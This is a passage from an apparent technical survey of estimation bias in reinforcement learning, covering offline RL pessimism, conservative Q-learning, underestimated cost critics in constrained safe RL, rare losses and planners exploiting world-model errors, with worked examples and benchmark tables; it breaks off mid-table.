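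Correcting the estimates themselves is harder. Giving more weight to payoffs from choices the agent was unlikely to make restored risk neutrality with two options but not with three. A stronger weighting that made the estimates unbiased turned the agent risk-seeking.

### When the correction comes too late

The hot stove effect protects an agent from a hazard only after the hazard has harmed it. Suppose an action gives a reward of 1 in 99% of attempts and −200 in the rest, so it is worth about −1 on average, while the alternative always gives 0. After one success, the action's average is 1, and a greedy agent keeps choosing it until the first loss, which comes after 100 attempts on average. There is an 87% chance that the loss comes within 200 attempts and pulls the average below zero, and the agent then switches to the safe option.

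This counts as successful learning if the agent can absorb a loss of 200, but the correction is worthless if the loss destroys the agent or kills someone. A bonus for rarely tried options would make matters worse by sending the agent back to the hazard. Jiang and Xie (2025) point out in *Offline Reinforcement Learning in Large State Spaces* that early mistakes do no harm in a simulator but can have serious consequences in clinical trials or online education, where the environment includes real patients or students.

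An agent can also lose the chance to correct its estimate when its designers stop training it. If they let it try the same action 50 times and then freeze its policy, there is a 61% chance that it has never seen the loss. In that case, it will keep using the action for as long as it is deployed, with about ten disasters per thousand uses, and its estimate will stay at 1.

### Learning from fixed data

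In *offline* reinforcement learning, the agent learns only from a fixed set of records, such as medical histories or logs of human driving, and can't try anything itself. This avoids accidents during training, but it also removes the agent's only way of finding out that it has overrated an action.

Suppose drivers in the logs take a bend at 30 to 50 km/h, and each extra 10 km/h saves time worth 1 point. A neural network that continues this trend will value 90 km/h at 4 points more than 50 km/h, although the car would leave the road. The logs contain no evidence against this estimate because the drivers knew that such speeds were dangerous and avoided them. When the people who collected the data acted cautiously, the most dangerous actions may well be missing from it.

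*Off-Policy Deep Reinforcement Learning without Exploration* (Fujimoto, Meger and Precup, 2018) calls the resulting mistakes *extrapolation error*. The error can be positive or negative for any one action, but picking the highest estimate favors positive errors, and bootstrapping then passes them on to the estimates for earlier actions. The problem also occurs without neural networks. As *A Survey of Reinforcement Learning For Economics* (2026) explains, an agent that keeps its estimates in a table never updates the entry for an action missing from the data. If that entry's random starting value is high, the maximum selects it.

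Fujimoto and colleagues tested this on Hopper, the simulated one-legged robot, with a standard actor-critic method called DDPG. They trained agents on three kinds of records:

- everything an earlier agent had experienced in a million steps of training with a lot of random variation in its actions;
- the experience of a second agent that was learning at the same time, with both agents training on identical data;
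- a million steps from an expert agent.

The agents learning from records did much worse than the agents that had produced them, and their value estimates were unstable or grew without limit. In the most informative test, both agents used the same algorithm and saw the same experience, yet the one that chose the actions did better in every trial. When that agent overrated an action, it tried the action and recorded the result, but the other agent could overrate a different action and never see it tried. In the expert test, the agent had only examples of good behavior, but it soon preferred actions the expert had never taken.

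In ordinary training, the same extrapolation can even help by leading the agent to explore. *A Tutorial* (2025), an introduction to offline learning theory, adds that it can also make the network's parameters grow so large that the network loses its ability to learn.

Designers can't easily catch these errors by estimating the chosen policy's value again from the same kind of records. Importance sampling, one unbiased method, gives more weight to records whose actions resemble the chosen policy's. But if the records come from random choices between two actions, only about one in a million will match that policy for 20 steps in a row. Jiang and Xie show that the data needed can grow exponentially with the number of steps. Methods that estimate values state by state avoid this growth, but they require records of the states and actions that the chosen policy would reach.

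Fujimoto and colleagues responded by restricting the agent's choices. Their method trains a second network to generate actions like those in the data, lets the agent adjust them slightly, and picks the action with the highest estimated value. They proved that, in environments with a finite number of states and no randomness, a version of this approach does at least as well as the policy that produced the data, starting from any state in the data. Planners that use learned models have a similar problem when their data don't correct the model's errors.

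### Subtracting the uncertainty

Pessimism leaves all actions available but lowers the estimates of those with little data. The usual form is a *lower confidence bound*, which is the estimate minus a penalty large enough to cover its likely error.

*Is Pessimism Provably Efficient for Offline RL?* (Jin, Yang and Wang, 2020) begins with a case in which an agent picks an action only because the data contain few examples of it. Suppose the data include 100 trials of an action worth 1 and one trial each of ten actions worth 0, and all payoffs have a standard deviation of 1. The standard error is then 0.1 for the good action's estimate and 1 for each of the others. A greedy agent, which picks the action with the highest estimate, chooses one of the ten worse actions about 82% of the time. If it first subtracts twice the standard error from each estimate, the good action's estimate drops to about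 0.8, but each of the others needs a raw estimate of about 2.8 to beat it, so the agent picks a worse action only about 3% of the time.

A short argument shows why this works. Let $\mu$ be an action's true value, $V$ its estimate and $\Gamma$ its penalty, and suppose every error is smaller than the penalty for that action. The agent chooses the action $c$ with the highest $V - \Gamma$. For any other action $b$,

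$$\mu_c \;\geq\; V_c - \Gamma_c \;\geq\; V_b - \Gamma_b \;\geq\; \mu_b - 2\Gamma_b$$

If $b$ is the best action, the agent loses at most twice the penalty on $b$, however uncertain it is about the bad actions. Without the penalties, the loss could be as large as $\Gamma_b + \Gamma_c$, which is large whenever the agent picks an action it knows little about.

Jin and colleagues extend this to tasks with $H$ steps by working backwards from the last step and subtracting a penalty at each one. If the penalties cover the errors everywhere, the value lost from a given starting state is at most

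$$2\,\mathbb{E}\left[\Gamma_1 + \Gamma_2 + \dots + \Gamma_H\right]$$

where $\Gamma_h$ is the penalty at step $h$ and the average is over the states and actions that the best policy would reach.

Here the data need to cover only the best policy, an assumption that Jiang and Xie call single-policy coverage. Much earlier theory assumed that the data covered every policy the agent might consider. For environments whose rewards and transitions are linear in known features, Jin and colleagues show that when the data cover the best policy well, the loss shrinks in proportion to $1/\sqrt{K}$, where $K$ is the number of recorded attempts. They also prove that no method can do much better in the worst case.

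That result requires valid penalties and data from the same environment in which the agent will act. If the data come from dry roads and the agent drives on ice, the penalties may be small where the errors are large. Even when the environment stays the same, valid penalties are hard to compute with neural networks, because networks trained on the same data can produce similar wrong estimates.

The penalty also makes an agent more likely to reject good actions that the data barely cover, as *PAC Guarantees for Reinforcement Learning* (2026) notes. Suppose the data again include 100 trials of an action worth 1, but the only alternative is an action worth 2 that was tried once. A greedy agent picks the better action 84% of the time, and the pessimistic agent only 21% of the time. An agent that can't test its estimates has to either choose overestimated actions more often or reject good ones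 more often. Where the unfamiliar action might cause an irreversible loss, rejecting a good option is usually the less harmful mistake.

### Conservative Q-learning

Kumar, Zhou and colleagues (2020), in *Conservative Q-Learning for Offline Reinforcement Learning*, found a way to be pessimistic without measuring uncertainty. Their method, *conservative Q-learning* (CQL), adds a term to the training loss that lowers high estimates in general and raises those of actions in the data. The agent minimizes

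$$\alpha\,\mathbb{E}_{s}\left[\log\sum_a e^{Q(s,a)} - \mathbb{E}_{a\sim \text{data}}\left[Q(s,a)\right]\right] + \frac{1}{2}\,\mathbb{E}_{s,a\sim \text{data}}\left[\left(Q(s,a) - y\right)^2\right]$$

The last part is ordinary training, which moves each estimate towards its target $y$. The bracket after $\alpha$ is the new penalty. Its first term is a smooth version of the highest estimate in the state, and its second is the average estimate for the actions in the data.

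Suppose a state has two actions, and the data contain only the first. The critic's estimates are 1 for the first action and 3 for the second, so the penalty is $\log(e^1 + e^3) - 1$, or 2.13. If the second estimate fell to 0, the penalty would be 0.31, so training pushes that estimate down. The penalty pushes the first estimate up just as hard, but the ordinary part of the loss keeps it near its target. The second action has no target because it isn't in the data, so the ordinary loss doesn't counter the downward push on its estimate.

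Kumar and colleagues prove that, for a large enough $\alpha$, the estimated value of the agent's policy is no higher than its true value. The required $\alpha$ shrinks as the data grow. The guarantee covers only the policy's average value in each state, so estimates for actions that are common in the data can still be too high. For simplicity, the proof also assumes that every action appears in the data. The driving example violates this assumption, so the theorem doesn't directly cover the case where extrapolation is most dangerous.

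In practice, the method prevented overestimation. The table shows the learned policy's estimated value minus its true value on three Hopper datasets, for CQL and for agents that use the lowest estimate from several critics.

| Data | CQL | Lowest of 2 critics | Lowest of 20 critics |
|---|---|---|---|
| Medium-skilled and expert agents | −43 | 3.7 million | 24,000 |
| Mixed experience | −11 | 15 million | 2,500 |
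| Medium-skilled agent | −7 | 26 trillion | 885,000 |

Taking the lower of two critics' estimates works fairly well in TD3, where the agent can try the actions it overrates. The same method failed completely on fixed data, and even taking the lowest of 20 critics left enormous overestimates. The data did not include some actions, so the critics' estimates for them were wildly unreliable, and even the lowest could be far too high.

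CQL scored best where the data mixed good and bad behavior. On data from random and expert agents for the simulated robot Walker2d, it scored 91 and the best earlier method scored 3, on a scale where an expert scores about 100. On data from a single policy, it was usually about as good as the best alternative. With 1% of the recorded experience from the Atari game Q\*bert, it scored 14,012, compared with 384 for a distributional version of DQN. But with 10% of the data from Asterix, it scored 156, below the distributional agent's 189.

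CQL lowers estimates for unfamiliar actions in familiar states. Once deployed, the agent may reach states unlike any in the data, where the penalty was never applied. Kumar and colleagues acknowledge that this shift can affect the policy.

### The cost of excess caution

How well a pessimistic agent does depends on the quality of its data. Ni, Derman and colleagues (2025), in *Long-Horizon Model-Based Offline Reinforcement Learning Without Explicit Conservatism*, give an example with two levers. The data contain only the first, which gives a reward of 1 half the time and 0 otherwise. With a large enough penalty for uncertainty, the agent pulls the first lever in all 100 rounds, even if the second always gives a reward of 1. An agent that instead averages over its possible beliefs about the second lever tries it briefly, then keeps pulling whichever lever is better. It loses a little reward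 if the second lever is worse and gains a lot if it is better.

Boldness does better in this comparison because the agent can keep learning after deployment and loses at most 1 on a bad pull. If the second lever could cause an irreversible loss, the brief trial would be dangerous.

Ni and colleagues built NEUBAY, a full agent based on this principle. It has no penalty for uncertainty and trains on imagined experience from 100 *world models*, which are learned models that predict what follows from an action. They also tested a version with a penalty. The scores below are averages over two sets of simulated walking and running tasks.

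| Weight of the penalty | D4RL tasks | NeoRL tasks |
|---|---|---|
| 0 | 80.1 | 64.7 |
| 0.04 | 79.8 | 61.5 |
| 0.2 | 80.4 | 59.8 |
| 1 | 73.1 | 58.3 |
| 5 | 57.4 | 42.5 |

On average, a small penalty made little difference on the D4RL tasks, and a heavy one clearly lowered scores on both sets of tasks. But results varied widely between datasets. On one Hopper dataset, adding a penalty raised the score from 54 to 106. NEUBAY was among the best methods on 5 of 11 low-quality datasets and 5 of 7 medium-quality datasets with moderate coverage, but on only 3 of 15 medium-quality datasets with narrow coverage. The best conservative method averaged 83.6 and 73.3 on the two sets of tasks, higher than NEUBAY on both.

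Removing the penalty was safe only because NEUBAY also controls overestimation by simulating hundreds of steps before it relies on a value estimate, so discounting leaves that estimate little weight. With $\gamma = 0.99$, an estimate 5 steps ahead keeps 95% of its weight, and one 300 steps ahead keeps 5%. When Ni and colleagues made the simulations much shorter, the agent severely overestimated values, and its scores often fell to nearly zero.

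These scores are probably inflated for every method in the comparison, because Ni and colleagues chose settings for each dataset by testing policies in the real environment. They describe this as common practice in the field. A hospital that can't test policies on patients would have to choose a pessimism penalty in advance, and the Hopper result suggests that a wrong choice could halve the score.

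Other recent methods try to reduce the drawbacks of pessimism. *Peng's Q(λ) for Conservative Value Estimation in Offline Reinforcement Learning* (Kim and Oh, 2026) combines conservative estimates with training targets that span several recorded steps. The targets then contain more real rewards, which keeps values closer to those of the policy that produced the data. This reduced excessive pessimism, and the method outperformed single-step methods on D4RL. *Pessimistic Auxiliary Policy for Offline Reinforcement Learning* (Zhang, Huang and Zhang, 2026) applies a lower confidence bound only when the agent picks actions for its training targets. This keeps unreliable high estimates out of the targets and improved several existing offline methods. Some language-model systems use a similar penalty when they pick the best of many candidate answers.

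Whether an agent is equally pessimistic across situations can matter more than how pessimistic it is. In *Generalization in offline RL*, Weltevrede, Spaan and Böhmer (2026) trained networks to control a robot arm with its shoulder at four points on a circle, then tested them with the shoulder at other points. The task differs between points only by a rotation. When the pessimistic values were equally low at all four training points, the networks stayed close to optimal, even when the values were too low by ten times the highest possible return. When the values differed between points, performance got worse as the pessimism grew.

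This matches the earlier observation that equal errors leave the ranking of actions unchanged. The theorem behind the experiment also requires the best action to remain sufficiently better than the others. Real data tend to break the symmetry because some situations appear far more often than others and so receive a smaller penalty. The most effective remedy in the tests was to train the policy to act the same way in rotated copies of each recorded state. This works only if the designer knows which situations are equivalent.

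## How estimates of danger come out too low

A penalty in the reward prevents accidents only if it is large enough. In the three-by-three cliff grid, an agent with accurate estimates took the slippery ledge because the penalty for a fall was only 30. Many safety methods therefore measure danger separately from reward and limit how much danger is allowed. The agent then has to predict how much danger lies ahead, and it tends to underestimate.

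### A limit on expected cost

In *constrained reinforcement learning*, the agent receives two numbers after each move: a reward and a *cost*, which is zero or more and records unsafe events. For example, a robot might incur a cost of 1 for every step in which it touches an obstacle or breaks a speed limit. The agent maximizes its average return while keeping its average total cost at or below a limit $d$:

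$$\max_{\pi}\ \mathbb{E}\left[Q_r(s,a)\right] \quad \text{subject to} \quad \mathbb{E}\left[Q_c(s,a)\right] \leq d$$

One critic estimates future reward, $Q_r$, and a *cost critic* estimates future cost, $Q_c$. A common way to combine them is to train the agent to maximize

$$Q_r(s,a) - \lambda\left(Q_c(s,a) - d\right)$$

The weight $\lambda$, known as the Lagrange multiplier, rises while the cost is above the limit and falls towards zero while the cost is below the limit. Suppose one action is worth 10 in reward and has a cost of 4, and another is worth 7 and has a cost of 1. The agent prefers the first action when $\lambda$ is below 1 and the second when $\lambda$ is above 1.

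### Why the lowest estimate is too low

When $\lambda$ is above zero, the agent looks for actions with a low estimated cost, so it tends to find actions whose cost it underestimates. Suppose four actions each have a true cost of 10, and the critic's errors are independent and normal with a standard deviation of 1. The lowest of the four estimates is then 8.97 on average. This is the mirror image of maximization bias. If the error $\epsilon_a$ on each action averages zero,

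$$\mathbb{E}\left[\min_{a}\left(Q_c(s,a) + \epsilon_a\right)\right] \leq \min_{a} Q_c(s,a)$$

Bootstrapping then passes the low estimate back to earlier actions, so the path to a hazard looks safer too. *Controlling Underestimation Bias in Constrained Reinforcement Learning for Safe Exploration* (Gao, Ding and colleagues, 2025) extends the argument to actor-critic methods, where the actor moves towards lower cost estimates without comparing every action. This argument assumes that the critic doesn't start with a bias in the opposite direction, as does Fujimoto and colleagues' argument about overestimated rewards.

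Actions are more likely to meet the limit when their costs are underestimated, even if the agent never tries to minimize cost. Suppose the limit is 25, and ten very rewarding actions each have a true cost of 26. With the same errors as before, each action has a 16% chance of appearing to meet the limit, and there is an 82% chance that at least one does. The actions that pass have an average estimated cost of 24.5, so the agent can't tell that they exceed the limit.

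### Why the level of a cost estimate matters

If an agent overestimates every reward by the same amount, it still ranks its actions correctly. Wu, Tang and colleagues (2024), in *Off-Policy Primal-Dual Safe Reinforcement Learning*, point out that cost estimates tolerate less error because training compares them with a fixed limit. Suppose a policy has a true cost of 28, the limit is 25, and the critic underestimates every cost by 5. The estimate is 23, so training lowers $\lambda$ when it should raise it. If this continues, $\lambda$ reaches zero and the agent pursues reward without regard to cost.

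An agent can avoid this failure by training only on fresh experience from its current policy and comparing the limit with the costs it actually incurred. It can then detect a violation even if every estimate is off by the same amount. Methods that reuse old experience need less data, but they usually compare the limit with the critic's estimate.

Li, Kooij and Spaan (2026), in *Off-Policy Safe Reinforcement Learning with Constrained Optimistic Exploration*, give the formula that converts a limit on the total cost of an episode into a limit on the critic's discounted estimate. With $T$ steps per episode, it is

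$$d = d_{\text{episode}}\,\frac{1-\gamma^T}{T(1-\gamma)}$$

With $\gamma = 0.99$, a limit of 25 over 1,000 steps corresponds to a limit of 2.5 on the critic's discounted estimate. An estimate that is 0.5 too low would let the agent exceed the limit by a fifth.

### Remembering unsafe states

Gao and colleagues measured the bias in the cost estimates of two standard methods. Constrained policy optimization (CPO) allows only small policy changes and checks the expected cost of each. PID Lagrangian sets $\lambda$ from the current violation, past violations added up over time, and the violation's rate of change. At various points in training, they ran each policy for 1,000 episodes and compared the average discounted cost with the critic's estimate. Both methods consistently and substantially underestimated costs across the tested environments.

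Their remedy, MICE, keeps a memory of states in which the agent incurred a cost. When the agent reaches a new state, MICE finds the ten most similar states in memory and adds an *intrinsic cost*:

$$c^I = \sqrt{\sum_{i=1}^{10}\frac{0.001}{l_i^2 + 0.001}}$$

Here $l_i$ is the distance to the $i$th remembered state, after a random projection has compressed both. If the new state matches all ten, the intrinsic cost is 3.2. If all ten are at a distance of 0.1 it is 0.95, and at a distance of 1 it is 0.1. MICE then rescales these values and trains the cost critic on the target

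$$c + \beta c^I + \gamma\, Q_c(s',a')$$

The weight $\beta$ rises if the critic underestimated the costs the agent went on to incur, and falls if it overestimated them. The weight also contains a factor that shrinks with each update, so the intrinsic cost eventually fades out. Gao and colleagues prove that the estimates then converge to the true costs, under conditions like those for Q-learning. An agent that has to avoid irreversible losses can't meet those conditions.

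The tests of MICE covered four navigation tasks and four tasks in which simulated robots run under a speed limit. Each method had six runs of 10 million steps, with a cost limit of 25 per episode. MICE greatly reduced violations in the navigation tasks and kept the average cost under the limit throughout training in the running tasks. Its rewards were similar to or higher than those of the other methods that met the limit. The paper shows these results as learning curves and doesn't count violations. An average cost under 25 still allows some unsafe steps in every episode.

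MICE's estimates were much closer to the measured costs, but this alone doesn't prove that accuracy prevented the violations. The intrinsic cost also has the same effect as a stricter limit. In Gao and colleagues' bound on the cost of an updated policy, the total intrinsic cost $I$ is simply subtracted from $d$:

$$J_C \leq d - I + \frac{\sqrt{2\varphi}\,\gamma\,\epsilon}{(1-\gamma)^2}$$

Here $J_C$ is the policy's true discounted cost, $\varphi$ limits the size of the policy change, and $\epsilon$ is the largest average change in expected cost that the new actions cause in any state. The bound gives little protection in practice. With the paper's settings of $\varphi = 0.01$ and $\gamma = 0.99$, the last term is 1,400 when $\epsilon$ is 1, but the discounted cost can't exceed 100 if each step costs at most 1.

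Two further tests suggest that MICE does more than add caution. When Gao and colleagues replaced the intrinsic cost with a constant of 3, 5 or 15, rewards fell, and a constant of 5 led to more violations than a constant of 3. A constant raises every estimate without showing the agent where the danger is. They also tried the reverse of TD3's rule, taking the higher of two cost critics' estimates. This reduced but didn't eliminate the underestimation in two navigation tasks, and MICE kept to the limit better.

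The memory is limited to hazards that the agent has already encountered. For tasks such as driving, where collecting unsafe experience is too expensive, Gao and colleagues suggest filling the memory from existing records.

### Adding a margin for uncertainty

Wu and colleagues found the same bias in SAC-Lag, a version of soft actor-critic with a cost limit that reuses old experience. Compared with averages over 100 test episodes, its cost estimates were far too low, and it often broke the limit. They replaced the single cost critic with several that differ only in their starting weights, and used an *upper confidence bound*:

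$$Q_c^{\text{upper}} = \text{average estimate} + k \times \text{standard deviation of the estimates}$$

If three critics estimate the cost of an action as 20, 24 and 28, the average is 24, which meets a limit of 25. The standard deviation is 3.3, so with $k = 0.5$ the upper bound is 25.6, which exceeds the limit.

The uncertainty margin raises uncertain estimates of danger, whereas the pessimism used with fixed data lowers uncertain estimates of reward. Wu and colleagues also added a stronger penalty for exceeding the safety limit, which made training steadier, and called the full method CAL. Without the margin ($k = 0$), CAL violated the limit much more often and never learned to meet it in two of the navigation tasks. Larger margins generally reduced unsafe behavior further, but a very large one also reduced the reward.

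They then tested CAL on an advertising platform, where it had to bid on behalf of advertisers without missing their targets for return on investment. The data covered 47,244 advertisers over four weeks, and the bidding policy could change only once a week. In the final week, CAL missed 17.3% of targets, compared with 19.5% to 23.1% for four other methods. Its total payments were more than twice those of the next best method, so it didn't miss fewer targets by bidding less.

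An agent that learns only from fixed data can't discover that it has underestimated a cost by incurring it. *Reward-Safety Balance in Offline Safe RL via Diffusion Regularization* (Guo, Zheng and colleagues, 2025) uses the same upper bound in this setting. Its method, DRCORL, also raises cost estimates for the agent's chosen actions during training and keeps the policy close to the recorded behavior. The table shows average costs in four tasks with a speed limit, scaled so that 1 is the highest cost allowed. CPQ also makes pessimistic cost estimates, while BCQ-Lag combines a method for fixed data with a Lagrange multiplier.

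| Method | Ant | HalfCheetah | Hopper | Walker2d |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| DRCORL | 0.89 | 0.00 | 0.79 | 0.30 |
| CPQ | 0.00 | 14.70 | 0.00 | 0.96 |
| BCQ-Lag | 8.40 | 63.94 | 14.92 | 0.07 |

DRCORL was the only one of seven methods to meet the cost limit in all four tasks. Pessimism about cost can still leave an agent too risky or too cautious. CPQ's cost was almost 15 times the limit on HalfCheetah, while on Ant it incurred no cost but earned less reward than the worst recorded attempt. Guo and colleagues don't test DRCORL without the upper bound, so it is unclear how much of its safety comes from the bound and how much from staying close to the data.

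Tests on real machines can be just as hard to interpret. In *A Safety Modulator Actor-Critic Method in Model-Free Safe Reinforcement Learning*, Qi, Yang and colleagues (2024) flew a small drone that had to hover without tilting or turning too far. Their method reduced the average number of violations from 242 to 48, but the comparison was with an agent that had no cost limit, and the method's distributional critic predicted rewards rather than costs.

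Other methods use cautious cost estimates to block actions as the agent operates. *Latent Q-Barrier Shielding for Safe In-Context Reinforcement Learning* (2026) takes the highest estimate from several cost critics, so one low estimate isn't enough for an action to be allowed. *Safe Exploration via Policy Priors* (2026) gives the agent a known safe policy that it can switch to when its cost so far, plus a pessimistic estimate of its future cost, exceeds the budget.

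Using several critics helps only to the extent that their errors are independent, as with a second estimate used as a veto. Suppose an action's true danger is one unit above the limit and each critic's error has a standard deviation of 1. One critic's estimate will fall below the limit 16% of the time. Five critics' estimates would all fall below it about once in 10,000 times if their errors were independent, but still 16% of the time if their errors were identical.

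### Predicting the worst outcomes

Accurate estimates of the average cost can still leave an agent exposed to very bad episodes. Yang, Simão and colleagues (2022), in *Safety-constrained reinforcement learning with a distributional safety critic*, therefore apply the limit to the average of the worst outcomes. If costs are normally distributed with mean $\mu$ and standard deviation $\sigma$, the average of the worst share $\alpha$ is

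$$\mu + \frac{\phi\left(\Phi^{-1}(1-\alpha)\right)}{\alpha}\,\sigma$$

where $\phi$ and $\Phi$ are the density and distribution function of the standard normal distribution. For the worst 10% of outcomes, this is $\mu + 1.75\sigma$. A policy with an average cost of 15 and a standard deviation of 10 meets a limit of 25 on average, but its worst tenth of episodes cost about 32.5.

The normal-distribution formula can be badly wrong about rare disasters. Suppose an action costs 200 in 1% of attempts and nothing otherwise. Its mean cost is 2 and its standard deviation is 19.9, so the formula gives 55 as the average of the worst 1%, when the true average is 200. For the worst 10%, the formula gives 37, when the true average is 20. A critic that predicts separate quantiles doesn't have to assume a normal distribution, but still needs enough examples of the disaster.

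Yang and colleagues' method, WCSAC, doesn't always keep the worst outcomes within the limit. *Safe on Average, Unsafe in the Tail* (2026) tested a version with a normal cost critic on four movement tasks, with three training runs per task. Each trained policy was tested for 100 episodes, and the average cost of the worst 10% was compared with a limit of 25. WCSAC met the limit in every run on only two of the tasks. OQ-SAC, the other method in the comparison, met it in every run on three tasks and in four of five runs on the fourth. In the remaining run, its worst 10% of episodes averaged 28.3.

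There is some evidence that better predictions of the worst outcomes reduce violations. *Trust Region-Based Safe Distributional Reinforcement Learning for Multiple Constraints* (2023) reports 1.78 times fewer violations than other safe methods in tasks with one cost limit. In *Safe Langevin Soft Actor Critic* (2026), training the cost critic a different way made its estimates of the worst outcomes inaccurate, and the agent then broke its limits.

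Li and colleagues counted collisions in a driving simulator. They trained agents with a cost limit close to zero, then tested each one on 2,000 drives in each of three scenarios: overtaking on a highway, crossing an intersection and turning at a T-junction. Their method, COX-Q, uses quantile cost critics and restricts exploration that would raise costs. ORAC uses the same kind of critics but restricts exploration less. SAC-Lag and CAL predict only average costs. The table shows totals across the three scenarios.

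| Method | Collisions in tests | Drives that ran out of time | Unsafe events in training |
|---|---|---|---|
| SAC-Lag | 282 | 2 | 5,290 |
| CAL | 245 | 19 | 3,958 |
| ORAC | 143 | 985 | 10,641 |
| COX-Q | 132 | 5 | 4,582 |

The two agents with quantile critics had about half as many collisions, though ORAC also failed to finish nearly a sixth of its drives. Each result comes from a single training run, so small differences may be due to chance. In its speed-limit tasks, COX-Q also drops the lowest cost predictions, much as truncated quantile critics drop the highest reward predictions. COX-Q didn't do this in the driving test, so that correction can't explain the result there. Even COX-Q had more than 4,500 collisions and off-road accidents while it learned, which would be unacceptable on a real road.

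### Losses too rare to appear in the data

All these corrections work poorly if the agent has never seen the danger. The earlier action, which gives a reward of 1 in 99% of attempts and −200 in the rest, has a true average of −1.01. But an agent that tries it 50 times has about a 60% chance of never getting the −200, in which case it will estimate the average as 1.

| Losses in 50 trials | Chance | Estimated value |
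|---|---|---|
| 0 | 61% | 1.00 |
| 1 | 31% | −3.02 |
| 2 | 8% | −7.04 |
| 3 or more | 1% | −11.06 or lower |

The estimate is unbiased, since these values average −1.01 when weighted by their probabilities. But agents that have seen a loss underestimate the action's value and avoid it, so nearly all the agents that keep using it have never seen a loss.

The problem is worse when an agent has several such actions. If it has ten and tries each 200 times, there is still a 76% chance that at least one will never have failed. If the safe alternative gives a reward of 0, the agent then chooses an action that has never failed.

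A separate cost critic doesn't solve the problem. In 61% of cases, all 50 recorded costs are zero, so nothing in the data would lead the critic to predict a cost. Several critics trained on the same records could all predict costs near zero, which would leave almost no disagreement to add as a margin. A distributional critic would predict no bad outcomes, and MICE would have no unsafe states to store.

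A margin based on the number of trials does better. If the chance of a loss on each trial were 5.8%, an agent would still complete 50 trials without one 5% of the time. A cautious designer could therefore assume a loss rate of 5.8% after 50 clean trials, which makes the expected loss 11.6 per trial if the size of a loss is 200. But the designer has to learn how large a loss could be from another source, because the records contain no example. The agent would need about 300 trials to have a 95% chance of seeing at least one loss that occurs 1% of the time.

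Wu and colleagues saw a milder form of this problem in one navigation task with rare costs, where even the upper confidence bound didn't overestimate costs early in training. Li and colleagues also found that their critics underestimated costs early in navigation training, and the agents broke the limit during the same period. Changing how the agents explored made little difference there. Li and colleagues concluded that underestimation is "the major bottleneck" for tasks with rare costs.

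### Why errors may be largest near hazards

Errors are likely to be large close to a hazard, partly because losses are rare and partly because a careful agent collects few samples in places it avoids.

Many hazards also have sharp boundaries, which a neural network may blur. Suppose a network can't distinguish between positions in a narrow strip along a cliff edge. In 95 of 100 recorded visits to the strip, the agent stayed on solid ground and received no penalty. In the other five, it stepped over the edge and received a penalty of 100. The average penalty is 5, so the network predicts 5 for the whole strip, which is 5 too high for solid ground but 95 too low for a step over the edge.

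If the agent becomes more careful and steps over the edge in only one visit out of 100, the network's prediction falls to 1, although the drop is as dangerous as before. The agent may then go closer again. Gao and colleagues describe a similar problem, in which a network forgets hazards the agent no longer visits, and they suggest that MICE's memory helps prevent it.

Blurring can also make an agent too cautious. If half the recorded visits had gone over the edge, the network would predict a cost of 50 for the whole strip, and the agent would avoid the solid ground too. The direction of the error depends on which side of the boundary most of the data came from. Careful behavior produces mostly safe examples, so the estimates tend to be too low.

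These are good reasons to expect larger errors near hazards, but there is little direct evidence. Gao, Wu, Li and their colleagues measured how the critic's bias changes during training, but not how it changes with distance from a hazard. A direct test would start many episodes at fixed distances from a hazard and compare the costs that follow with the critic's estimate at each distance.

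## How planners exploit errors in learned models and values

An agent can also plan, using a world model to predict where whole sequences of actions would lead and comparing them before it acts. This can help it avoid a danger several steps ahead. But the optimizer's curse applies to sequences too, so a planner tends to pick ones that its model overrates. Researchers call this *model exploitation*.

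### Planning one move

TD-MPC2, a widely used agent for controlling simulated robots, plans at every time step:

1. It samples 512 sequences of three actions, some at random and some from its learned policy.
2. It runs each sequence through the world model, which predicts the state and reward after every action.
3. It scores each sequence by adding up the predicted rewards and a learned value for the final state, which stands in for everything after the third step.
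4. It samples new sequences around the highest-scoring ones and scores those too, for six rounds in all.
5. It takes the first action of one of the best sequences, observes what really happens, and plans again.

Chang, Henaff and colleagues (2026), in *The Surprising Difficulty of Search in Model-Based Reinforcement Learning*, write the score of a sequence of $N$ actions as

$$\sum_{t=0}^{N-1}\gamma^t R(z_t,a_t) + \gamma^N Q\left(z_N, \pi(z_N)\right)$$

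Here $z_t$ is the predicted state, $R$ the predicted reward, and $\pi$ the learned policy, which supplies the action after the plan ends. Most of the score usually comes from the last term. If every step gives a reward of 1 and $\gamma$ is 0.99, the three predicted rewards add up to 2.97 and the final value contributes 97.03. A 10% error in that value changes the score by 9.7, more than three times the predicted rewards combined.

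### Why a longer search can find a worse plan

Suppose the true values of most sequences follow a normal distribution with mean 0 and standard deviation 1, and the planner's model predicts them perfectly. For one sequence in 1,000, however, the model misses a drop and predicts a value of 10 when the true value is −20.

| Sequences searched | Chance of choosing the drop | Average predicted value of the choice | Average true value of the choice |
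|---|---|---|---|
| 10 | 1% | 1.6 | 1.3 |
| 100 | 10% | 3.2 | 0.4 |
| 1,000 | 63% | 7.5 | −11.5 |

A longer search is more likely to find an error in the learned model or values. Several rounds of sampling can make this worse, because the planner samples around the action sequences it scores highest and so concentrates its search near any it has overrated.

Tian, Wen and Li (2026), in *A Plan or an Adversarial Example?*, measured how planners exploit errors in published world models that predict from images. In their Wall task, an agent has to pass through a door between two rooms. The planner uses the *cross-entropy method*. In each round it samples 300 action sequences, keeps the best 30, and samples the next round around them. They ran the plan from every round in the simulator. 56% of plans reached the goal after 11 rounds, 39% after 30 and 28% after 60, even though the predicted distance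 to the goal kept shrinking.

Researchers tested 13 combinations of world model, task and planner, and counted how often the final plan failed on a problem that an earlier round of the search had solved. This happened on 14% to 68% of those problems in seven combinations, but on at most 8% in the other six, so a long search doesn't always do harm. On the Wall task, the bad plans exploited a mismatch between position labels and images in the training data.

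The model's predicted distance to the goal barely distinguished failed plans from successful ones. On a scale where 0.5 is guessing and 1 is perfect, it scored 0.51 on Wall and 0.55 on Cube, where a robot arm moves a cube. Limiting actions to the range in the training data cut the share of lost problems on Wall from 52% to 37%, but the share stayed at 16% on Cube, where nearly all the actions were already in range.

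Tian and colleagues' remedy is to check whether a plan's actions fit its predicted states. A small network takes two successive predicted states and estimates the total movement that the actions between them must have produced. If the planned movement is much larger or smaller than this estimate, the planner lowers the plan's score. This raised success on Wall from 39% to 76%, close to the 82% of a model retrained on corrected labels. The check misses errors where the predicted movement is right but the agent overrates the place where it ends, because the actions and states still agree.

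In most of these tests, the agent ran each plan to the end without replanning. Replanning can correct some mistakes, but the check also helped agents that replanned, raising success on Cube from 70% to 81%.

### Overrated actions that the planner never tries

*TD-M(PC)²* (Lin, Wang and colleagues, 2025) compared TD-MPC2's value estimates with the average return over 100 episodes in four tasks. The errors were much larger for robots with more joints to control.

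| Task | Numbers in each action | Value error |
|---|---|---|
| One-legged robot, standing | 4 | 15% |
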